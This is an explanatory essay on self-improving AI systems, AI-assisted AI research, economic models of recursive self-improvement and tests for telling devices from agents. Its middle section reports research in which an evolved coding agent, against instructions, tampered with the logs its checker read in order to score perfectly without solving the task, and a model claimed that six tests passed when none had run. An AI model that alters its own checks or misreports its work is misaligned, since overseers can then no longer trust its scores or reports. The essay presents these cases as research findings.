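If the machine keeps its present program, it continues searching, so the value of keeping that program already includes any better replacement the search might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine cannot get stuck with a change that looks good but rules out a better one. A rewrite can also replace the proof searcher. Because the proof covers the effects on all later rewrites, the design doesn't need an endless series of loops, each improving the one below it.

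Suppose such a machine controlled the car's throttle and earned a reward for every second within 1 km/h of the set speed. It might find a routine that computes the same commands in half the time. Proving that this helps would be fairly easy, because the proof needs little beyond facts about the computer. Raising the gain from 2 to 3 would be much harder to justify, because the proof would also need facts about hills, wind and the car's response. If the axioms give the car's mass as 1,000 kg, the machine could prove that a rewrite helps when it actually makes the car drive worse with a caravan. The proof therefore guarantees an improvement only if the axioms are accurate. Stability proofs for adaptive controllers had a similar weakness, because they did not cover the fast effects that designers had left out of their models.

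Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments his Gödel machine would never prove any rewrite useful.

In practice, the length of the search is a bigger obstacle. If a program tries all proofs in order of size, the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries out short programs that generate proofs, and gives each program w a share of the time

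P(w) = K^(−l)

where K is the number of instructions in the programming language and l is the length of the program. If a suitable program takes f steps to produce its proof, the searcher needs roughly f / P(w) steps to find it. Schmidhuber calls this an optimal order of complexity, because the factor 1/P(w) does not grow with the difficulty of the task. But the factor can be enormous. For a program of 20 instructions in a language that has 50, it is 50^20, or about 10^34. A computer that carried out a billion billion steps a second would need about 300 million years, even if the program itself took only one step.

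*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out a further difficulty for systems built on language models. Even a tool for running tests, which seems certain to help a program that writes code, has an effect that depends on the model's training and on the task, and nobody has axioms from which to derive that effect. Schmidhuber remarked that if a rewrite has no proof, people cannot do much either. This isn't convincing, because engineers constantly adopt changes they have tested but never proved.

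### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit code. A coding agent is itself code, so improving one is another coding task, and an agent that becomes a better programmer may also become better at improving itself. The system starts with one simple agent, built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. It then repeats five steps:

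1. It selects a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system scores the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. The child joins the archive, unless it has lost the ability to edit code.

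The selection rule favours agents with high scores and few children. Each agent has a weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become the next parent. This keeps the search from settling too early on one design. In the main run, the best agent's line of descent included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

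That run used SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source Python software. After 80 rounds, the share of solved tasks had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent, measured on at most 200 of the tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about 22,000 dollars. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score on the full set rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

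A human programmer might have made many of the changes. One agent replaced its command for overwriting a whole file with one that edits a chosen passage and makes no change if the passage occurs more than once. Other changes let an agent attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best solution.

The researchers removed or changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the best scores in per cent, with Polyglot scores from a subset of the tasks.

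| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always selects the best agent as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

When the original agent made every change, the system still reached 39 per cent on SWE-bench. So about 19 of the 30 points that the complete system gained can come from trying many variants and keeping the good ones, without self-improvement. The other 11 points are evidence that better coding agents make better editors. The complete system also produced more child agents that could still edit code, 51.3 per cent compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made every change.

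Chance may account for part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues report the variation between runs only for the complete system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3. The complete system cost more than twice as much as the version with the unchanging editor, which cost about 10,000 dollars. Both versions ran for the same number of rounds, so the comparison does not show which would do better for the same money.

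Some of the improvements carried over to other models. The best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks when run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent on the same model. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, had only a small advantage on the two Claude models, solving 33.3 and 36.8 per cent of the tasks compared with the original agent's 32.0 and 35.6. Some of its changes may therefore have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

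### Raising the score without doing the task

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the system the goal of preventing language models from faking tool use. Models sometimes write out an imaginary use of a tool and its result instead of using the tool. In one case, the model reported that six tests had passed although it had run none of them. The researchers scored agents on how well they prevented this in three coding tasks, with a maximum score of 2.

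One agent scored 1.67 and did reduce the problem. Another reached the full score of 2 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. Against its instructions, it had altered the record-keeping that the check relied on, so the check no longer found anything wrong. The researchers call this objective hacking. Someone had to inspect the agent's changes to discover it, since the score was perfect.

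A cruise control set to 90 could do the same if it could edit the software of its own speedometer. A speedometer that always showed 90 would give it a perfect record at any speed. The evolved radio and the driving policies that exploited flaws in a simulator also earned high scores in ways their designers had not intended, but they did not alter the instruments that measured them. An agent that edits its own code can alter such an instrument if any part of the instrument is in that code.

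The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they found that hacking was more frequent when it was not hidden. Hiding it was not enough here, because the program still read records that the agent produced. Keeping those records out of the agent's reach would have blocked this trick, but it would not help with a score that leaves out something people care about. For example, if the car's reward counts only how closely it holds its speed, it could still learn to jerk the throttle even with an accurate speedometer. Zhang and colleagues connect their case with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

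### Agents that edit their method of improvement

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the instructions that guide the diagnosis in step 2, which the researchers wrote for coding agents. The system also relies on its tasks and its self-improvement both requiring coding skill. An agent that became better at writing poetry, for example, would not necessarily become better at editing its own code.

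Later systems changed different parts of the method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. An agent that solves 35 per cent of the tasks but whose children solve 45 per cent may be a better parent than one that solves 40 per cent but whose children solve 38. Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) singles out Gödel Agent and Hyperagents for making the modification procedure itself editable.

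*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on the Darwin Gödel Machine. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The first meta agent's instructions are little more than one line telling it to modify any part of the code. It receives the earlier scores but no advice about what to improve.

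The main experiment ran for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. The agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and write reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to move. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, it had to raise its body as high as possible. This requires jumping, but an obvious reward function only teaches the robot to stand tall. The table gives median test scores from five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

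| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents with an unchanging meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Complete hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The zeros for paper review make the progress look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the rise to 0.71 came from learning how to submit an answer. The hyperagents' lead over the version that people had adapted by hand is not statistically significant. Hyperagents therefore seem to have done about as well as a method that experts had tailored to each task, without needing the experts. On coding, they went from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot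 benchmark, ending slightly behind the older system, which had the advantage of instructions written for coding.

A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the improvement procedure itself had improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. To isolate the skill of making improvements, they stopped the meta agent from changing, let it produce 50 new task agents, and measured how much the best one improved on the initial task agent.

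| What the researchers carried over | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 |
| The meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. In the earlier runs, meta agents had added a program to track scores over time and a store of written notes. One note recorded that one earlier version had judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, while another was more balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths. Tracking scores and keeping notes are useful for almost any task, which probably explains why they helped with mathematics.

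The gain of 0.62 again includes the step from unreadable to readable answers. The advantage also shrank when the researchers allowed more time and let the meta agent keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.64 and those without it scored 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experience gave them a faster start, but it is not clear that it raised their final scores. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

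### What the self-rewriting systems leave fixed

The Gödel machine has the fewest fixed parts, but it is only a theoretical design. The two working systems don't change most of what people set up around them.

| | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Not part of the design | Fixed | Fixed |
| Procedure that proposes changes | Editable after a proof | The agent's code is editable, the diagnosis is fixed | Editable |
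| Test that a change must pass | A proof from the designer's axioms, which a proven rewrite may replace | Fixed benchmark and scoring | Fixed tasks and scoring |
| Selection of parents | None, since there is only one program | Fixed formula | Fixed formula in the main experiments |
| Computing budget | The hardware and the machine's lifetime | 80 rounds | 100 rounds in the main experiment, or about 84 million tokens |

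Zhang and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which hyperagents also changed how they select parents. The researchers kept the scoring fixed, partly for safety and to prevent agents from gaming it. They note that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware and its objective, and present their work as moving this boundary outward.

In Cariani's terms, both working systems adapt their coordination, and they can now also edit some of the mechanisms that do the adapting. Their criteria come entirely from outside. A hyperagent can rewrite its method of improving at paper review, but it cannot reject predicting a conference's decisions as a poor goal.

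### AI systems that help to build their successors

The frozen model limits what any of these agents can achieve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that an agent could in principle rewrite the script that trains its own model, but they did not attempt this because training a large model takes so much computing. AI companies routinely train new models, and they increasingly use their current models to help. This forms a larger loop in which the weights change, although people still take part.

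Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, came to use AI to write its code. Until 2023, its staff wrote their code and documents themselves. Over the next two years they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited entire files. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped on average eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but considers the real productivity gain unclear. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor entirely on its own, has not happened yet.

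Lines of code are a poor measure of how much research an AI system does. A researcher may spend an afternoon deciding which experiment is worth running, and an agent then writes 3,000 lines to run it. By that measure, the agent did nearly all the work. Agents can also write more code than a task needs, which raises the count without advancing the research.

Even a real increase in coding speed has a limited effect on the whole project. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast. The project then takes

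0.5 + 0.5 / 8 = 0.56

of its former time, which makes it 1.8 times as fast. Coding that took no time at all could only double the speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and The Next Web writes that Anthropic has run into a textbook example of it. If the extra code also takes longer to review, the gain is smaller still. A company could speed things up by reviewing less, but it would then be less likely to notice an agent that had raised its score without doing the task.

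Spending is another indication of how much researchers use agents. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about 150 dollars by June and roughly 600 dollars by late August. Willison guesses that the jump from late July came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers rely on agents far more than they did at the start of the year, but a more expensive model could raise spending without any increase in useful work.

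### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI could make AI research faster without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. Two researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists (METR, 2026). The paper uses simple models of how AI may speed up AI research to examine whether the rapid progress of the past five years is likely to accelerate.

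A very small model is enough to show why the answer could go either way. Suppose that each time AI systems become twice as capable, by some agreed measure, research becomes a times as fast. The easier discoveries have now been made, so the next doubling takes b times as much work. Then

time for the next doubling = (b / a) × time for the last doubling

If the last doubling took 12 months, the following ones could go like this:

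| | Next doubling | The one after | The one after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 1.2 | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 6.1 months |
| a = 1.2, b = 1.5 | 15 months | 18.8 months | 23.4 months |
| No help from AI (a = 1), b = 1.5 | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

When a is larger than b, each doubling comes sooner than the last. The growth in the first row could not continue indefinitely, because it would mean infinitely many doublings within four years. At some point researchers would have to wait for new chips, or for experiments that more intelligence cannot shorten, and a would fall.

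In the second row, the third doubling takes 23.4 months with AI's help and 40.5 without it. Progress still slows, because the problems get harder faster than AI's help improves. A company in this position could truthfully report that AI had made its research much faster, even though the feedback was too weak to sustain itself.

Finding out which row is closest to reality requires estimates of both a and b, and the available figures on code and spending provide neither. The row can't be identified from the speed of progress alone either, because companies have also been buying more chips and hiring more people. The answer may differ between one company and the whole industry. If a company with a = 1.2 could also use its rivals' discoveries, and this raised its a to 1.6, the doublings would start to come faster, although no company could have achieved this alone.

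## Tests for telling a device from an agent

A thermostat turns a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It has little in common with a hyperagent that edits its own code, but people who have tried to define the difference between a device and an agent disagree about which one a thermostat is. They also disagree about cruise control.

### The dispute over the thermostat

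Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared about ten definitions of an agent and proposed their own. Under their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this definition because its output does not normally affect its later input and because it stops between runs. A thermostat meets every condition, so they place it at the low end of a scale that has humans at the top. Cruise control belongs near the thermostat because opening the throttle changes the speed it measures next.

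The definition lets a designer supply an agent's goals, so the words "its own agenda" don't exclude either device. Franklin and Graesser admitted that this made the class of agents too large to be useful. They wanted researchers to define narrower classes by adding properties such as learning or planning.

In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) calls the thermostat automated but not autonomous. He lists five functions and counts an agent as autonomous if it performs at least one of them. The table applies his list to two kinds of car.

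| Function | What it involves | Simple cruise control | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Interpreting complex or ambiguous sensor data | Reads a speed that needs no interpretation | Identifies vehicles, people and obstacles |
| Reflection | Building and updating a model of the surroundings | Has no such model | Keeps track of what is around it |
| Goal management | Choosing which goals to pursue in the present situation | Has one goal, set by the driver | Balances safety against progress |
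| Planning | Working out how to achieve the chosen goals | Applies its formula | Computes a path |
| Self-adaptation | Adjusting behaviour, goals and plans through learning and reasoning | Keeps the same rule | Changes its goals after an unexpected event |

The thermostat fails the test for an agent because it has a fixed set of goals and an explicit rule for switching between on and off, and its temperature readings need no interpretation. The test doesn't require learning, so a chess-playing robot can qualify as an agent through planning alone.

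A test that requires only one function is easy to pass. A self-tuning cruise control estimates the car's mass and updates that estimate during the drive, which is arguably a small case of reflection. Sifakis does not discuss such controllers, but this one would probably count as autonomous under his wording.

For some control engineers the question is one of degree. *Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy*, a 2018 paper by Antsaklis and Rahnama, defines autonomy as the ability to attain a set of goals under a set of uncertainties. Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025), in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, quote their conclusion that every autonomous system is a control system. Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, uses cruise control as an example. Its goal is a roughly constant speed, and the uncertainties include hills, wind, the road surface and the age of the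 car. He proposes a formula:

level of autonomy = measure of the goals × measure of the uncertainties

A fixed controller has a low degree of autonomy, and an adaptive one has more because it tolerates larger changes in the car. Two controllers are easy to compare when one copes with everything the other does and more. If one copes with steeper hills and the other with heavier caravans, ranking them requires deciding how much extra caravan weight is equivalent to one per cent of slope.

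Baker and colleagues distinguish autonomy, which is deciding what needs doing, from control, which is carrying it out. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous because it replaces the person who would decide when and where to vacuum. By that standard, most of the autonomy in a car with cruise control belongs to the driver who chose 90 km/h.

### Predicting behaviour from rules and from goals

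Whether a system counts as an agent depends on how each author defines the word. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tries to calculate the answer from the system's behaviour. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of explanatory stances. An observer can predict a system from its physical make-up, or treat it as a rational agent and predict it from its supposed beliefs and desires. The second method, called the intentional stance, works well for animals and badly for falling stones. Saying that a stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

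Orseau and colleagues turned this into a contest between two sets of predictions. One set comes from a mixture of devices, each described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The other comes from a mixture of agents, each described by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Md is the probability that the device mixture gave to the behaviour that actually occurred, and Mg is the probability that the agent mixture gave to it. If the observer starts out undecided between the two, Bayes' rule gives

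P(agent | behaviour) = Mg / (Md + Mg)

Suppose an observer watches a driverless car pass eight junctions, where it can turn only left or right. The device mixture contains every rule of the form "turn left with probability p". The agent mixture contains two goals, reaching the station and reaching the hospital. At each junction, one turn is best for each goal, and the same turn may be best for both.

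The observer knows neither p nor how reliably a goal-seeking car would choose the best turn, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. In both cases the average is

x!·y! / (x + y + 1)!

For the rules, x and y are the numbers of left and right turns. For a goal, they are the numbers of best turns and other turns. Mg is the average of the results for the two goals. In all three trips below, half the turns happen to be best for the hospital.

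| Trip | Turns that are best for the station | Md | Mg | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four left and four right | 8 of 8 | 0.0016 | 0.0563 | 0.97 |
| Eight left | 4 of 8 | 0.1111 | 0.0016 | 0.01 |
| Eight left | 8 of 8 | 0.1111 | 0.0563 | 0.34 |

On the first trip, the goal of reaching the station explains all the turns, which otherwise look irregular. On the second, "always turn left" predicts every turn and neither goal helps. On the third, the rule and the goal of reaching the station predict the same turns, but the device is somewhat more probable because the agent mixture gave half of its weight to the hospital. If the station had been the only goal, P(agent) would have been exactly 0.5.

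The thermostat resembles the third trip. "If the temperature is below the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" predict the same switching and are about equally simple. Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and Orseau and colleagues describe it as on a knife edge between device and agent.

Simplicity matters because a general version of the test halves a description's weight for every extra bit of length. If the thermostat's goal took two more bits to write down than its rule, Mg would be a quarter of Md and P(agent) would be 0.2. Another year of watching the thermostat would not change this, since both descriptions would still make the same predictions. The cruise control is much like the thermostat, since its formula and its goal of holding 90 km/h are both short.

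Other reactive systems are clear cases. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from 2016, included a trained network that could choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device requires a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but its goal of winning at Go is easy to state. The intentional stance can therefore suit a system well even if the system's rule never changes.

### The grid-world results

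Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moved through a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. A device could base its next move only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. With 24 such situations and four possible moves, this allowed about 10^14 fixed rules, which the devices in the mixture could follow with varying reliability. An agent's possible goals were the four balloons. The researchers chose the triangle's movements themselves so that they could compare the results with what an observer would expect.

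| Movement | P(agent) |
|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Below 0.000001 |
| Following the walls | Below 0.000001 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 0.08 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 0.999 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | 0.99999 |
| Setting off for one balloon, then changing to another | Above 0.999999 |

The triangle that took 66 steps scored higher than the one that went straight to its balloon, although it made many more mistakes. A longer journey supplies more evidence, and the balloon was hard enough to reach that simply reacting to walls was unlikely to produce even a clumsy route. The result for random movement is less meaningful because neither mixture predicted it well, and the test has no third option, so it has to divide the probability between them.

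The last row depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that the triangle could change its goal, which they built into the agent mixture for that path. When they required the triangle to keep one goal throughout, the mixture predicted the same path so poorly that, by the same formula, P(agent) would fall below 0.000001. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers, and present it as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

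### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this approach fails when a system has few possible behaviours. In the simplest case, after the car has made a single turn, the formula gives a probability of 1/2 for the rules and 1/2 for each goal, whichever way the car went. P(agent) is then 0.5, so the observer has learned nothing.

Their other objection is that the test considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, so it stops the water without trying to. The objection is probably too strong for this rock, because "it stays where it is" is also a very short description of its behavior. The objection is stronger for a complicated mechanism that does the right thing by accident, since no rule would describe its behavior as briefly as the goal does.

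Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse between two squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with a probability of

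0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and one that goes left gets it with a probability of 0.30. Now the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Going right succeeds with a probability of only 0.30, so a mouse that has had enough rounds to learn about the new ice will go left. It will also go left if the ice stays the same but the experimenter usually puts the cheese there.

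A further experiment identifies what the mouse is after. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice, so its position must have mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure for identifying which variables in a system are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the procedure gives the correct answer under assumptions that few real systems meet exactly, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can set each part of the system however needed.

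### The reversed throttle

Applying the test to the cruise control means changing what its commands do to the car. Suppose a fault reverses its corrections, so that every newton it adds to the base force takes a newton away. With the gains of 600 and 100 from the original car, the characteristic equation becomes

1000s² − 550s − 100 = 0

Its roots are about 0.69 and −0.14. The positive root means that an error grows, doubling about once a second. If a gust leaves the car 0.1 m/s too slow, the controller commands more force, but the engine delivers less. Four seconds later the car is 1.3 m/s too slow. Soon after that, the car is coasting, even though the controller's command is still rising.

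The cruise control fails the test because the same rule still produces its commands, even though the commands themselves have changed a great deal. More time would not change the rule. A mouse that kept slipping the wrong way would eventually go left, but the cruise control would respond to the fault in the same way on every journey.

This experiment also distinguishes the two descriptions that Orseau and colleagues could not separate for a working thermostat. If the heater starts to cool the room, a thermostat that follows the rule "heat when it is too cold" will still turn the heater on when the room is too cold, while one with the goal of keeping the room warm will leave it off. The thermostat follows the rule, so new observations would be evidence against the goal.

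### Including the designer

Kenton and colleagues also conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if its heater cooled the room instead. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent under the definition.

Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. Most trained policies would change only if someone retrained them in an altered environment. The training process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not. They consider this insight important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

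The same reasoning seems too generous when applied to a spoon. If soup behaved differently, people would make spoons of another shape, so the spoon and its makers together would also pass the test. But the people do all the adapting, as they do with the thermostat. Retraining is different because nobody has to work out the new policy. If an engineer reverses the throttle in a simulator and restarts the training program, the program will find a driving policy that pushes the throttle the other way.

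The two tests disagree about a network that plays Go well but no longer learns. Orseau and colleagues use AlphaGo's network as an example of a system that is very natural to describe in terms of goals. The same network would probably not count as an agent under the causal definition, because if someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, it would keep choosing moves that were good under the old rules. The first test is useful for predicting the network's next move in an ordinary game, but the second is more useful to someone worried about unfamiliar conditions.

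The verdict on frozen policies holds only generally, because some systems can respond to a change in their controls while their weights stay fixed. Suppose a network with a memory has trained on thousands of simulated cars, half of them with reversed throttles. It may learn to press the accelerator briefly, observe the result and choose its later commands accordingly. It would then cope with a reversed throttle in use, although none of its weights change. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. A language-model agent with frozen weights can also read a message that its controls are reversed, and may act on it. Whether that counts as adapting its policy depends, as with an agent's saved notes, on what the policy includes.

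### Nussbaum's controller

Adapting to a reversal does not require a network or even much of a memory. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum published a controller that finds out which way its own commands work. It consists of two equations:

u = k²·cos(k)·y

dk/dt = y²

For the car, y is the measured speed minus the set speed, u is the correction, and k is a stored number that rises whenever there is an error. As k rises, k²·cos(k) swings between positive and negative values, and the swings get larger. Eventually the correction has the right direction and enough strength to remove the error, and k stops rising.

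Here u is an acceleration in m/s², and positive values slow the normal car down. The car is on a level road, has the same mass and drag as before, and starts with k at 0. An initial error of 1 m/s raises k to about 1.4, where it stays. Then a fault reverses the throttle and a gust causes another error of 1 m/s. The error grows by about 3 per cent until k passes 1.57, where the cosine changes sign. The corrections then work again, the error disappears, and k settles near 2.1.

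By the causal definition, this controller has a good claim to be an agent, because its response to an error changed sign when its commands began to affect the car differently. Its two equations stayed the same throughout, but that may not disqualify it. Kenton and colleagues count the mouse as an agent because experience in earlier rounds changes what it does in later ones, and the mouse's way of learning may be just as fixed.

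Few people would call Nussbaum's controller autonomous. It has one measurement, one stored number and one goal, which somebody else chose. It can also adapt badly. If a mechanic repairs the throttle and another gust causes an error of 1 m/s, the speed strays by about 6.4 m/s, or 23 km/h, before k reaches a suitable value. Because k can never fall, repeated gusts will eventually push it through further changes of sign even if nobody touches the throttle.

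Kenton and colleagues could reasonably reply that they set out to define agents and do not claim that every agent is autonomous in a richer sense. The controller also violates their proofs' assumption of optimal choice, since an optimal system would not let the car stray by 23 km/h to rediscover a setting that had worked before. Still, the example shows that adapting to a reversed control is not enough for autonomy, because a controller made of two equations can adapt in this way.

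### How the choice of frame affects the answer

The result of the causal test can also depend on how the same controller is described. Suppose the engine delivers only half the force that the cruise control commands. On a level road, the integral term raises the command from 1,250 to 2,500 N, and the car returns to its set speed. If the policy is the complete PI rule, it has not changed, so the cruise control fails the test. But under the equivalent description from earlier, a proportional rule with an adjustable base force F0, the policy has changed, because F0 has doubled in response to the controller's actions affecting the car differently. The cruise control then passes, at least for this change. It still cannot cope with a reversed throttle, because F0 would move in the wrong direction.

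Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their procedure, which classifies variables only relative to the others in the model. If a model of a human driver leaves out the driver's foot movement, the procedure will label the throttle opening as the decision. If the model leaves out the driver's real goal, the procedure may label a means to that goal as the goal.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on choices that the system itself does not settle. They begin with four conditions for agency, based on earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer must make such a choice before checking each condition.

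Someone who studies cruise control can draw the boundary around the controller, the whole car, or the car and its manufacturer. This choice determines what counts as an action, because a throttle command is an output of the controller but an internal event in the car. Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' point that the source of an action depends on the variables in the model.

Goals are harder still, because an observer can find one for any behaviour. The observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Similarly, if a reward function gives zero to every outcome, any behaviour is optimal. To rule out such empty goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or goals that help with prediction.

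"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" extends to adaptation the earlier point that whether a system counts as a continual learner depends on the chosen basis. It cites the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who remarked in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Two sensible people could disagree about the cruise control with the weak engine because they apply different standards.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they have not yet formally defined a reference frame or given a proof. Their examples show that a bare claim such as "the thermostat is an agent" is incomplete, but their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary goes further than those examples. The speed of a passenger on a train also depends on a frame, but it is a matter of fact once someone specifies the ground or the train. Likewise, once an engineer specifies the PI rule as the policy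 and a reversed throttle as the change, it is a matter of fact that the cruise control fails.

Some frames also suit a given purpose better than others. An engineer deciding whether a car needs a safeguard against reversed wiring should draw the boundary around the car as sold, because the designers will not be there when the fault occurs. A company asking whether its training method will produce policies that exploit a faulty simulator should include the training process. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible criterion.

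### Measuring the degree

Later researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal instead of sorting systems into two groups. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues compare predictions based on a goal with blind guessing. Guessing assigns each of the car's left or right turns a probability of 1/2. If the car always takes the best turn for the station, a model that assumes this goal can predict every turn almost with certainty, a gain of about 1 bit per turn. If the car takes the best turn 75 per cent of the time, the gain is about 0.19 bits, and if it turns at random, there is no gain.

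This gives a useful scale without requiring a separate mixture of devices. But a car that always turns left still gets the full score if left happens to be the best turn at every junction. To find out whether the car is heading for the station, someone would have to close a road or move the station and watch what the car does next.

*From Prediction to Self* (2026) comes closer to measuring an agent's influence on what it observes. The experiment trains two predictors on the same signal, one given the system's internal state and its action, the other given only the internal state. The "agency gain" is the difference in their accuracy. When the researchers trained the system directly to increase this gain, it settled on an almost constant action and the gain fell to zero, because the second predictor had learned to account for an action that barely varied. It worked better to have the system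 compare four possible actions at each step and choose the one that made the two predictions differ most.

The measure therefore records how much the variation in the actions helps with prediction, and misses the effect of a constant action. On a level road without wind, a cruise control sends a nearly constant command and would score close to zero, although the car would slow down at once if the command stopped.

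## Where standards and law draw the line

Standards bodies and legislatures, unlike theorists, have to choose a frame in advance, because manufacturers need to know which rules apply before they sell anything. The main engineering standard for driving automation classifies systems by who does the driving. The European Union's AI Act classifies them mostly by how they got their rules. American regulators of medical software also ask whether an algorithm changes after they have approved it.

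### SAE J3016 and the driving task

The levels of driving automation that carmakers quote come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE first published the levels in 2014. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, still uses them.

The standard describes who performs the "dynamic driving task". This is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, such as steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to hazards, and planning manoeuvres. The task does not include choosing the destination.

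| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road and deals with failures | Example |
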